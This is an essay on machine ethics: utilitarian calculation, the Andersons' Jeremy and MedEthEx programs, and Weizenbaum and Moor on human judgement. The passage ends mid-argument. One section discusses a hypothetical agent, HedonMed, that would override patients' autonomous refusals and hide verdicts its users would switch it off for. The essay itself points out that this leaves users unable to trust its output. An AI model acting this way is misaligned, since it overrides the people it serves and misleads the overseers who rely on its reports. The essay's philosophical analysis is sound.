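# Can Computers Perform Moral Reasoning? What Calculation Adds to a Moral Theory and Where It Stops

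## What a moral calculation consists of

A moral calculation ranks options using numbers for how good their possible outcomes are, the probabilities of those outcomes, and a rule for combining the two. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, described a procedure of this kind in the 1780s, and later writers gave it a form that a short computer program can carry out. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a machine that runs such a program is reasoning about morality or only doing a sum that somebody else set up. Much of that disagreement is about what goes into the sum and who puts it there.

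### Bentham's calculus

Bentham held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. In the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he explained how to measure them. The value of a single pleasure or pain to the person who feels it, considered by itself, depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. For judging an act that causes it, Bentham added fecundity, the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow, and purity, the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not. The seventh and last factor is extent, the number of people the act affects.

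The procedure starts with one person whom the act directly affects. We add up the value of all the pleasures the act seems likely to bring that person, both immediate and later, then do the same for the pains and subtract the second total from the first. We repeat this for everyone else whose interests are involved. Finally, we subtract the total net pain of those who lose from the total net pleasure of those who gain. The result is the good or bad tendency of the act for the whole community.

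The chapter defines no unit of pleasure and works through no numerical example. Bentham did not expect anyone to go through the whole procedure before every moral judgement, but offered it as a standard that real deliberation could approach more or less closely. He also denied that it was new, since people who value an estate in land already consider how long the owner will hold it, how certain possession is and how soon it will begin. But he admitted that they never consider the intensity of the pleasures the land will yield, because that depends on what each owner does with it. This exception matters because intensity is the only quantity on his list that cannot be determined from a calendar or a record of past cases.

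### The modern sum

*The Hedonistic Calculus*, a set of notes for an ethics course at Lander University, tries to turn the list into arithmetic. Intensity runs from 0 to 10 for pleasures and from 0 to −10 for pains. Students multiply intensity by duration to get the size of the pleasure, multiply that by the probability that the pleasure will occur, and repeat this for each person. Nearness is harder to quantify, so the notes have students decide what later sum would be exactly as good as one dollar in a week. One student's answers were $10 in a month, $110 in a year and $12,000 in twenty years. Another student would give different figures, so two people who agree on all the facts about an act can still calculate different totals.

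The usual modern version is simpler and uses a single number, the utility, to represent how good an outcome is, for one person or overall. Bentham instead used "utility" to mean the property by which a thing tends to produce benefit or prevent harm, as LibreTexts' *Utilitarianism* explains. Philosophers now use "utility", "welfare" and "well-being" more or less interchangeably, according to *Introduction to Utilitarianism*. Bentham's list also passed into economics through Jevons, who quoted its first four circumstances at the start of his account of pleasure and pain as quantities in *The theory of political economy*.

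With utilities in hand, the value of an option *a* is

V(*a*) = Σᵢ Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) × uᵢ(*o*)

Here *o* runs over the outcomes that the option might lead to, and *i* runs over the people who count. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if one chooses option *a*, and uᵢ(*o*) is the utility of that outcome for person *i*. The formula multiplies probability by utility for each person and each possible outcome, then adds up the results. The option with the highest total ranks first. The formula includes most of Bentham's circumstances. Intensity and duration are part of the utility, certainty is part of the probability, and extent is covered by the sum over people. Fecundity and purity are treated as later effects, which belong in the description of each outcome. Nearness is left out unless someone decides that later benefits count for less and discounts the utilities.

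### Two programmes

Suppose a health department can afford one of two programmes. Programme A would give 100 people 2 units of utility each, and it has a 0.9 probability of working. Programme B would give 20 units each to 10 people who are worse off than those 100, and it has a 0.8 probability of working. A programme that fails benefits no one.

| | People | Units each | Total if it works | Probability | Expected total |
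|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.9 | 180 |
| Programme B | 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.8 | 160 |

Both programmes would produce 200 units if they worked, so programme A ranks first only because it is more likely to work. Its expected total is 180 units whether it succeeds or fails for all 100 people together or for each of them separately. The arithmetic does not use one fact from the description, that the people in programme B are worse off.

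Everything on which the result depends was there before the first multiplication. The inputs, meaning what someone must give a moral calculation before it can start, were these:

- the options, A and B and no others;
- the people who count, 110 of them;
- the probabilities, 0.9 and 0.8;
- the utilities, 2 units and 20 units a head.

The department also had to supply the aggregation rule, which combines many people's utilities into one ranking. Here the rule was to add them up.

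Each of these can change the result. A third option, such as running a smaller version of both programmes, might beat A and B, but it can't be chosen if nobody lists it. The choice of whom to count can also decide a case by itself. LibreTexts gives the example of a housing development that would please its new residents and the builders and harm no other human being, but would require culling badgers and destroy the habitat of birds and stray cats. Leaving out the animals makes the development an easy choice, which it may not be once their pain is counted. The utilities of 2 and 20 imply that each person in programme B gains ten times as much as each person in programme A. That is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's, and the Lander University notes describe such comparisons as the main problem for the calculus.

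In *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991), the computer scientist James Gips drew up a similar list for machines. He wrote that a robot that judges actions by their consequences could work with ways of describing the situation, generating possible actions, predicting what each would lead to, and evaluating the results. He thought prediction extremely hard, but he placed the "ethical" part of the system in the evaluation. That seems right but incomplete, because a list of possible actions that omits the decent one is also morally defective.

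### The theory behind the rule

A moral theory, a general account of what makes acts right or outcomes good, determines what counts as utility and which aggregation rule applies. Gips showed how much the rule matters by writing the evaluation as a weighted sum, in which each person's good is multiplied by a weight. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while a pure altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight. Equal weights produce the utilitarian sum, and heavier weights for people who are badly off produce a different one.

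Act utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one with the greatest expected sum of utility. Each person's utility counts equally, and nothing counts except utility. On this theory programme A is the right choice. (Some utilitarians look to the consequences an act actually has and not to those one could expect; *Types of Utilitarianism* lists this among the distinctions within the family. Since nobody can rank options by results that have not happened yet, a calculation made in advance has to use expectations.)

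Prioritarianism is the theory that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) distinguished it from utilitarianism and from a belief in equality. How much a benefit counts depends on how badly off the recipient is in absolute terms, not compared with others, just as people at high altitude would struggle to breathe even if nobody lived lower down.

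Prioritarians claim that an equal benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. This is different from the familiar point that a given sum of money does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, which utilitarians accept and have already allowed for in the utilities. Parfit stipulated that each unit in his examples is a roughly equal benefit, whoever gets it.

Suppose we multiply the benefits of programme B in the example by a weight to reflect this. At a weight of 1.1, programme B scores 176 and A still ranks first. At 1.2, B scores 192 and ranks first. The two programmes tie at 1.125. Parfit was explicit that the theory does not tell us how much priority to give, and that we "must simply use our judgement." So a computer that has been told to be prioritarian still needs a weight before it can rank the programmes.

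Using a single weight is also a simplification. Someone who gains 20 units becomes better off with each one, so on a strict reading the twentieth unit should count for less than the first. Risk is a further complication, because a prioritarian has to decide whether the extra weight depends on how well off people can expect to be or on how well off they end up. McCarthy, a philosopher who rejects the priority view, points out that early discussions of it mostly did not mention risk.

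Other theories fit the formula poorly or not at all. Suppose the department had promised the ten people that it would fund programme B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classic utilitarianism holds that breaking a promise is wrong because of the future effect on other people, not because a promise was made. The promise would enter the sum only as disappointment or lost trust. Under a deontological theory, which judges acts at least partly by what kind of act they are, the promise itself is a reason to fund B, and the table has no entry for it.

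Anyone who programs a machine to rank outcomes has already taken a side in moral philosophy. In comments that appear in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper told the builders of one experimental robot that they were assuming an essentially consequentialist approach was correct, though she was willing to call the robot ethical in a limited sense.

### Calculation and moral reasoning

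Moral reasoning means finding the morally relevant facts, seeing what they count for or against, weighing them and reaching a justified verdict. In a well-known case, a student in occupied Paris asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or join the Free French in England. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) uses the case to illustrate how much happens before weighing begins. The student had already identified his mother's claim and his country's as what mattered, and had not given the same importance to eating French cheese or wearing a uniform.

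Judging a fact's moral significance can be just as hard. The same article asks whether a contract for surrogate motherhood is more like an agreement with a babysitter or with a prostitute. Everyone can agree that the surrogate is paid, but the moral significance of the payment depends on which comparison is better.

The calculation for programmes A and B exercises neither of the first two abilities and only part of the third and fourth. Somebody had already selected the relevant facts, and the plus signs and the sizes of the numbers had fixed what those facts counted for. The calculation did weigh a better chance of success against a worse one, but only on a scale that came with the problem. It also produced a verdict with part of a justification, since the working shows that A comes first if the inputs and the rule are right. But if one of the ten people in programme B asked why the department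 should simply add benefits up and ignore how badly off she was, she would find no answer in the working.

A utilitarian can resist this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article allows that on a purely "calculative" utilitarianism, perhaps Bentham's own, nobody needs to notice that a situation raises a moral issue, since every choice poses the same problem of maximising utility. Finding the relevant facts then means forecasting and measuring, and the rest is arithmetic. This position is consistent, but it depends on one particular theory being true, and a calculation that assumes the theory cannot provide evidence for it.

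The article also gives two reasons to doubt that moral reasoning could ever consist only of applying a theory, even the correct one. First, people test theories against their convictions about particular cases, and may give up a theory when it implies something they cannot accept on reflection. Second, any theory that captures the complexity of morality will contain considerations that conflict, and its priority rules will not cover every case. Utilitarians will reply to the second reason that their theory contains no such conflicts, because it judges acts by a single sum. The first is harder for them to dismiss, since many of them also defend their theory by pointing to what it implies about particular cases.

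Three questions about computers remain in dispute:

- What does calculation add, once somebody has fixed the utilities and the rule?
- Could a machine work out the inputs, or even the choice of moral theory, instead of receiving them?
- Would more computing power change the answer to either question?

John Stuart Mill conceded that people generally cannot do the calculations utilitarianism requires, and he recommended that they rely on rules of thumb learned from experience. A fast enough computer might seem to make those rules unnecessary.

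There are three competing answers to these questions. The first is that ethics can be computed. *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) cites act utilitarianism as a well-known theory that supports this answer. The second is that machines can calculate, but people must judge which ends to pursue and what matters in a given case. The third is that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots that are trained on large amounts of text, already reason morally, because they can pick out the relevant considerations in an ordinary description of a case and argue from them to a verdict.

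## The view that ethics can be computed

On this view, the right action follows from the facts of a situation by steps precise enough to program, and a machine could carry out those steps at least as well as a person. Its defenders point to small programs that already produce moral verdicts. They don't claim that anyone has programmed the whole of ethics, but they expect methods that work for one theory or one kind of dilemma to work for others.

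### From Leibniz to machine ethics

In the late seventeenth century, the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz planned a language of symbols that would let people calculate with ideas as they do with numbers, in morals and metaphysics as well as mathematics. Two philosophers who disagreed would then have no more need to argue than two accountants, and could sit down and say "Let us calculate". Leibniz never completed the language. Bentham's calculus, a century later, was much less ambitious because it needed only one quantity, pleasure minus pain.

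In 1991 Gips repeated a saying that people have only one question, "What do I do now?", which they answer over and over. That makes ethics look like something a program could do by taking in a description of a situation and returning an action.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have probably done the most to write such programs. In *Robot Be Good* (2010), they answered people who think that machines cannot compute ethics. They conceded that most ethicists doubt whether utilitarianism captures everything of ethical concern, but wrote that the theory at least shows that "a plausible ethical theory is, in principle, computable."

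One working program is enough to refute the claim that no program could follow an ethical theory. It does not show that the theory is correct, and the Andersons decided that the theory their program followed was not.

### Jeremy

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes their first program, Jeremy, which follows hedonistic act utilitarianism. This theory counts pleasure as the only good and displeasure as the only bad. The user types in a description of an action and the name of a person it affects. The user then chooses one of five levels of pleasure for that person, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three likelihoods: very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. The user repeats this for everyone the action affects, and then for every other action under consideration.

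Jeremy converts the five levels to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the three likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total. If several actions tie, it displays them all, because they are equally right under the theory.

Suppose a man is deciding whether to spend Saturday visiting his mother or going to a football match with a friend. He might enter estimates that give these results:

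| | Visit his mother | Go to the match |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Friend | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| The man himself | 0 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Net pleasure | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Jeremy would tell him to go to the match. The Andersons' full formula has a third factor, which this version of the program leaves out to keep the form short:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

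The sum includes everyone the action affects, and the user might enter duration in days. If the mother went on enjoying the visit for three days and every other effect lasted one day, the visit would score 4.3 and the match would still score 1.3. Including duration, which the simplified program omits, can therefore reverse the program's advice.

### Why a machine might do better than a person

Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version of Jeremy could follow the theory better than people do. People tend to make a rough guess at which action will turn out best, they favour themselves and those close to them, and they often settle on the first few actions that occur to them. An ideal Jeremy would do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and consider every possible action. Speed also matters when a decision affects a very large number of people, as a president's might. In *Robot Be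 Good*, Anderson and Anderson add that strong emotions often lead people to behave unethically. A machine without emotions could still perceive people's emotions and include them in its calculations.

An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute goes further, claiming that a machine's computation of utility and its impartiality are both more reliable than a human's "could ever be".

The advantage in arithmetic is real, though it hardly matters with only six products to add. Impartiality is harder to secure. Jeremy gives the mother's pleasure the same weight as the man's, which he might not do himself. But the man also estimates her pleasure, and he may underestimate it if he wants to see the match. Jeremy can also miss options, because it compares only the actions its user has typed in. A better program could suggest others, such as taking his mother to the match, but it would need some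 way to generate them.

The Andersons gave up on the theory for a different reason. They thought it was consistent and complete and could be made practical, but most ethicists believe it conflicts with firm intuitions about particular cases. In some cases, for instance, it would permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. The Andersons concluded that a machine needs a theory with more than one basic duty.

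### MedEthEx

The Andersons took their model from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 listed seven prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is one that a person should try to fulfil unless a stronger duty overrides it. The list includes keeping promises, making amends for wrongs and not causing harm. Ross gave no procedure for deciding between conflicting duties and told people to rely on intuition. The Andersons objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they already want to do.

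Their later program, MedEthEx, is meant to supply the missing procedure for one kind of medical dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health-care worker recommended, and she must decide whether to try again to change his mind or accept his decision as final. Three duties bear on the choice: nonmaleficence (not causing or allowing harm), beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare), and respect for the patient's autonomy. Each possible action gets a score for how far it satisfies or violates each duty.

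| Score | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Likely to prevent severe harm | Likely to improve quality of life significantly | Accepts a fully autonomous refusal |
| +1 | Likely to prevent some harm | Likely to improve it somewhat | Accepts a refusal that is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | No likely effect on harm | No likely improvement from either action | – |
| −1 | Likely to allow some preventable harm | Gives up some likely improvement | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
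| −2 | Likely to allow severe preventable harm | Gives up a significant likely improvement | – |

A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands his condition and the likely consequences of refusing, nobody is pressuring him, and no pain, medication or irrational fear is distorting his choice. Autonomy never scores −2 because nobody is proposing to force treatment on him. There are three levels of harm that treatment might prevent, three levels of benefit it might bring, and two kinds of refusal, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases.

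The team gave the program four of these, with the correct answers:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and will probably die without it. The health-care worker should accept his decision.
- A patient refuses a medicine that could only ease the symptoms of a virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. She should accept.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he no longer has cancer. She should try again.
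- A patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, and his doctor believes that depression lies behind the refusal. The doctor should try again.

The program also received each case with its ranking reversed, as an example of a wrong ranking. It then used inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules in logical form, to find rules that fit all the right rankings and none of the wrong ones. It started from the rule that every action is better than every other and narrowed this rule until it no longer fit any of the wrong rankings.

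The resulting decision principle was that a health-care worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or give up a large benefit. This means accepting the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases and challenging it in the other 7. The principle gave the same answers as the ethicists in all 14 cases that were not used to train the program.

In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson work through one case numerically. A patient's religion forbids him to take medicines, so he refuses an antibiotic that would probably prevent some complications, though not severe ones. He understands the consequences of refusing.

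| | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The last column is not part of MedEthEx. It shows the single sum that the program dropped. Adding the scores favours trying again, while the Andersons say that medical ethicists would accept the refusal. MedEthEx compares the two options on each duty separately. Accepting the refusal scores 3 points higher on autonomy, and under the first rule the program learned, a lead of 3 on autonomy decides the case whatever the other scores are.

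Anderson and colleagues held that simple weights could not express the relations between the duties either, and two of their 18 cases show why. In one, a refusal is not fully autonomous and will lead to some harm, with no further benefit at stake. Trying again is correct. It scores 2 points better than accepting on harm and 2 points worse on autonomy, so harm must carry more weight. In the other, the refusal is fully autonomous and the harm is severe. Accepting is correct, and it scores 3 points better than trying again on autonomy but 4 points worse on harm. Autonomy must carry more weight here, so no set of weights fits both cases.

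However, this depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead of +2, then weights of 1.05 for harm, 0.55 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would produce the right answer in all 18 cases. A defender of single sums could fairly reply that MedEthEx is a roundabout version of a sum in which a free choice counts for a lot.

The Andersons reused the principle in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine, and in a humanoid robot called Nao. A doctor enters the time the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to develop, and similar figures for the benefit. Nao uses these to calculate how the scores change hour by hour, and reminds the patient once the principle favours doing so. If the patient still refuses and could come to harm or lose considerable benefit, Nao emails the doctor. In this narrow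 setting, the machine calculates some of its own moral scores from medical estimates.

### What programming a theory can reveal

The Andersons believe that this kind of work helps ethics as well as engineering. They say the principle MedEthEx learned was implicit in what ethicists already thought, but nobody had stated it. They quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "AI makes philosophy honest". A programmer has to specify what happens when two duties conflict, a step philosophers can skip by writing only that the duties must be balanced.

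They also describe how a program could expose a gap its makers did not know about. Suppose two dilemmas have identical scores on every duty, yet ethicists recommend different actions. Either the dilemmas differ in some morally relevant feature that nobody has represented, or the scale is too coarse. A program that stores every case as a row of numbers will find the mismatch immediately, whereas a person working from intuition might never notice it.

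This second claim seems to me*less* open to doubt than the first.

Philosophers already knew that Ross's theory lacks a decision procedure, since Ross never meant it to provide one. MedEthEx added a definite procedure for one dilemma. Under it, any harm is enough to justify a second attempt, but a loss of benefit is enough only if it is large.

The method can extend beyond duties that someone can score. *Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, reports on a 2016 seminar where researchers compared ways of putting moral theories into a form that machines could use. Utilitarian reasoning becomes an optimisation problem, such as maximising expected total utility. Logics of obligation and permission can express theories that don't judge acts by their consequences. List and the economist Franz Dietrich proposed a format that covers a large class of theories of both kinds. It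 specifies which properties of the options matter in a given context, such as breaking a promise, and which sets of properties are better than others.

This is good evidence that computing ethics does not require utilitarianism. But a format does not supply the theory it expresses, and Fisher and colleagues say that nobody has completely formalised common-sense morality, whose rules are often vague, depend on context and conflict with one another.

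### An agent with a single duty

Some defenders of the view think the Andersons were wrong to abandon utilitarianism. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that an artificial agent should eventually be a satisficing hedonistic act utilitarian. To satisfice is to choose an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The argument has two premises:

1. Human agents have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare.
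2. Artificial agents have the same duties as human agents.

It follows that artificial agents have that one overriding duty too. To defend the second premise, the paper considers whether machines might have an extra duty always to defer to human judgement, and rejects the idea because human judgement is prone to prejudice. The argument depends mostly on the first premise, which gets less support. The paper says it has no room for a full defence of consequentialism, and mainly argues that rival theories make doubtful assumptions, such as that there is a divine lawgiver or a fixed human nature.

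The paper considers the objection that moral values don't come in numbers. In its example, John arrives fifteen minutes late for George's wedding and offers him $15 to make up for it. George would be offended, and a larger sum would not help, because John seems not to understand what friendship is. The paper argues that anyone who builds ethics into a machine has to put numbers on values, including those who start from rights or duties. It adds that this may be less hopeless than it looks, because patients who find it strange when a doctor asks them to rate their pain from 1 to 10 usually arrive at a number or a range with some urging.

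The first reply has some force against MedEthEx, which scores respect for autonomy at −1, +1 or +2, but it overstates the similarity. The paper describes EthEl as adding up its scores, whereas the Andersons' programs compare each duty with a threshold and never trade points on one duty for points on another. The logics that Fisher and colleagues describe can represent an obligation without giving it a number.

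The paper calls its imagined agent HedonMed. When HedonMed lacks the time or information to finish a calculation, it falls back on rules of thumb, an idea from the philosopher R. M. Hare. It would usually respect a patient's autonomy, because feeling in control of one's life is an important part of happiness. But in rare cases it would override even a fully autonomous refusal for the patient's welfare, which EthEl would never do. The case of the patient who will die without his antibiotic might be one of these.

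The paper counts a decision as "good enough" if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. Neither of the man's options for Saturday passes that test, since the visit would displease his friend and the match would displease his mother. Most hard choices likewise have no option that passes. The paper's last sentence also gives the agent a duty to produce the greatest good, which is maximising, not satisficing. HedonMed would also withhold any verdict so shocking that its users would switch it off. That may be prudent, but users then couldn't tell whether a verdict was the result of the calculation or the most they would tolerate.

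### Who supplies the inputs

The view is weakest on where the programs get their inputs. Jeremy's user supplies the options, the people, the likelihoods and every utility, and the program cannot check whether the utilities are right. If the man in the example had rated his friend's enjoyment of the match as "somewhat pleasurable" instead of "very pleasurable", the match would have scored 0.5 and Jeremy would have recommended going to his mother instead.

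MedEthEx depends on ethicists at every stage. Its duties come from a textbook, Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Ethicists decided what the scores mean and wrote the questions that turn a user's answers into scores. The correct verdicts came from a discussion by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the team's own ethicist. The 14 successes therefore show that the program could extend expert judgements consistently, but not that those judgements were sound, because the same experts supplied the standard for marking the answers. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* concedes that HedonMed would also start from expert intuitions, and asks where else anyone could begin.

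Anderson and Anderson reply that a person following utilitarianism would need the same information about intensity and duration. They treat gathering this information as a separate problem from computing the right action once one has it. Their reply answers anyone who thinks human utilitarians have an advantage over Jeremy, but a critic can accept it and still say that most of the moral reasoning lies in supplying the information, whoever does it.

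In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson also expect the objection that ethicists disagree. They respond that most ethicists reject relativism, that disagreement on issues such as abortion can hide a good deal of consensus elsewhere, and that writing dilemmas in numbers may resolve a dispute or at least show where it lies. Where no consensus exists, they think machines probably should not act. That rule is sensible for a robot in a care home, but it considerably limits the view that ethics can be computed, because it confines the machine to questions people already agree on. Even in medicine, it is hard to choose a moral theory as a starting point, as Meier, Hein and colleagues explain in *METHAD*, which presents an algorithm from Munich for advising on moral dilemmas in hospitals.

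In a later paper, *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) propose that a program should learn more of its inputs, including the relevant features of dilemmas and the duties themselves, through a dialogue with ethicists. The program would start out committed to at least one duty and add another, or a finer scale, whenever the ethicists gave different answers to two cases that looked the same. If one duty proved enough, that would favour a theory with a single principle. The program would choose the categories, but the ethicists would still decide which action was right in each case.

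## The view that machines calculate and people must judge

Supporters of a second view think that people must keep judging what matters and which action is right, as ethicists did for MedEthEx. They accept that a machine is often better than a person at working out what follows from a set of values and estimates.

They often run together three claims:

- Machines should not set ends, meaning the basic goals and values, and their order of priority, by which people judge actions.
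- Machines cannot judge, because seeing what matters in a case takes something that nobody can write into a program.
- Machines cannot act for moral reasons, even when they do exactly what those reasons favour.

None of these claims follows from another. Someone who expects machines to judge individual cases well may still refuse to let them choose a society's goals. A machine might also reach the right verdict every time without caring about anyone the verdict affects.

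### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the first chatbot, ELIZA, in the 1960s. He later became one of the best-known critics of his field. The subtitle of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* is *From Judgment to Calculation*, which is the direction he thought society was moving in.

SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short guide to the book from the Social Science Research Council, presents its crucial distinction as one between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computational activity, so people can eventually program it. Choosing is the product of judgement, which can take in emotions and other things that are not mathematical. Someone who judges can compare apples and oranges without first turning each into a number. (Whether some options really have no common scale is a problem about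 utilities.)

In the example of the two health programmes, the computer decides between them when it ranks A above B, but that ranking relies on the department's earlier choice to give every unit of benefit the same weight no matter who received it.

Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might even be "correct", but he held that computers would make them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept." He compared computers to people who enter a foreign culture, whose decisions are bound to rest on grounds inappropriate to the context.

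*The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) connects this with the philosopher Hannah Arendt, whom Weizenbaum quoted on government policy-makers who "did not judge; they calculated". Berry also quotes Weizenbaum's earlier warning, from 1972, that if no human is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", people have no basis on which to challenge it. This is a serious worry for anyone who receives a verdict without reasons, but much less so when the system gives its reasons.

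### An informed outsider

James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A physician from outside a community may make better medical decisions than anyone in it. Likewise, a computer that will never have bacterial infections may make very good decisions about them. Moor also pointed out that "bases" could mean either the computer's internal workings or the justifications it could give. He thought Weizenbaum had not shown that people must always reject either.

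Moor first addressed the objection that computers do not decide anything. In a narrow sense, deciding is only making a selection, as when someone picks a card for a magician. In a broad sense, it includes looking for possible actions, evaluating them and selecting one on that basis. Moor's example of the broad sense was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an early machine learning researcher. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position using a weighted combination of board features. As it played more games, it changed the weights and tried different features, and it eventually beat a champion.

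Moor considered how well computers make a given kind of decision to be an empirical question. In 1979 he thought nobody knew whether computers would ever match people at most kinds of decisions. He was as critical of researchers who had announced thinking machines in 1958 as he was of Weizenbaum.

The evidence we need to judge how well someone makes decisions depends on the standards for those decisions. Under clear standards, we can classify every decision as correct or incorrect. A horse either wins or loses, so if a gambler regularly picks winners, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Justifications matter more as the standards get fuzzier, because some decisions become hard to classify. Nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, but we can check her reasons for individual grades.

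Moor's example of a computer working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections, often before a laboratory had identified the bacteria. It had more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion or action, and it could show doctors how it reached a recommendation. Experts sometimes disagree about the best treatment, so MYCIN's record could never be completely clear-cut, but in a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

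Most moral decisions fall under fuzzy standards. MedEthEx had a clear record only because its makers treated the ethicists' answers as correct. When ethicists disagree about a case, applying Moor's test would mean assessing the quality of the program's reasons. Moor thought it conceivable that a computer acting as a judge would one day give outstanding reasons for its decisions, ranging from detailed precedents to "a superb philosophical theory of justice". He added that this might never happen, but that nothing makes it impossible.

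This test has a weakness, because a well-presented bad argument can persuade people. Human judgement also remains the standard, since people assess the justifications. But that does not show that the computer has no judgement of its own, any more than a teacher marking an essay shows that the student has none.

Moor, like Weizenbaum, worried about uncritical trust in computers. In one example, a company announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only found the 20% of employees with the least seniority. Managers chose to cut jobs and to go by seniority, then presented their choice as a calculation.

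### Who sets the ends

Moor considered and rejected three rules that would restrict computers. The first would keep computers from making decisions that people want to make themselves, the second would reserve for people the decisions they make more competently, and the third would forbid computers to make any decision that people cannot override. He challenged the third rule by imagining computers that drive cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers cause, while accidents rise sharply whenever a passenger takes over. There would then be a strong moral argument for removing the override. Moor concluded that we should use computers wherever doing so serves our values and goals better.

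His one exception was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. His examples were human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. He reasoned that these values are the ultimate norms by which we judge everything else, so by definition we have no further values by which to evaluate them. Since we want computers to work for our ends, he concluded, we should not let them change those ends, for instance by promoting the welfare of computers at the expense of people.

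We can use Moor's empirical test to measure how well a computer serves a goal, but not how well it picks ultimate goals, because that would require a further goal to measure against. The same is true of a person, so this limit gives us no reason to prefer that a person pick them. That preference comes entirely from the second step, which concerns whose goals they are, so it would hold even if the computer were wiser than we are.

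A critic might answer that we should want good ends, not merely our own. Slave-owning societies had their own ends, and changing those ends would have been an improvement. Moor's rule partly accommodates this objection, because it prohibits computers from deciding on new ends, but a computer could still argue for them and leave people to decide.

Moor thought his exception would limit computers very little, because our basic goals stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them. That seems right about the goals but not about the priorities among them. The choice between programmes A and B depends on the weight given to benefits for the worse-off people, which sets the priority between doing the most good in total and helping those who are badly off. A weight of 1, which gives those people no extra priority, is as much a moral position as a weight of 2.

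Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues against Moor that we can't stop computers from choosing values, because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined with computer decision making.

Suppose a modern successor to MYCIN has to recommend one of two antibiotics. The broad one would cure a patient with a probability of 0.95 and the narrow one with a probability of 0.9, but wide use of the broad one makes resistant bacteria more likely in later patients. If the programmers tell the system only to cure the current patient, it will recommend the broad drug every time. That goal gives no weight to later patients, though the programmers may believe it is purely medical. If the system instead learned from doctors' past prescriptions, it would adopt some trade-off between present and future patients that perhaps nobody ever considered.

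This is a good objection to the idea that people can settle the ends first and hand over the rest as a value-free task, but it may not refute Moor's view. Even if a system contains priorities, people can keep the authority to set them by examining the system's trade-offs and changing the ones they reject. Moor held that people remain responsible for asking why a computer's decisions serve their values better. But they have to find a trade-off before they can correct it, which is harder when a system learned it from data than when it follows a list of rules.

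Some developers now try to give a machine values. Anthropic has written a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants from its language model, Claude. In a passage quoted in an article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, the company favours "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". Anthropic selected those values, as Moor would require. But Johnson's objection applies when the model has to weigh them against each other in situations the company did not foresee.

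### Whether a code can capture morality

Even if people set all the ends, a machine might be unable to judge what they require in a particular case. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use an argument of this kind against autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without direct human control. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post about their paper, sets the argument out in steps:

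1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

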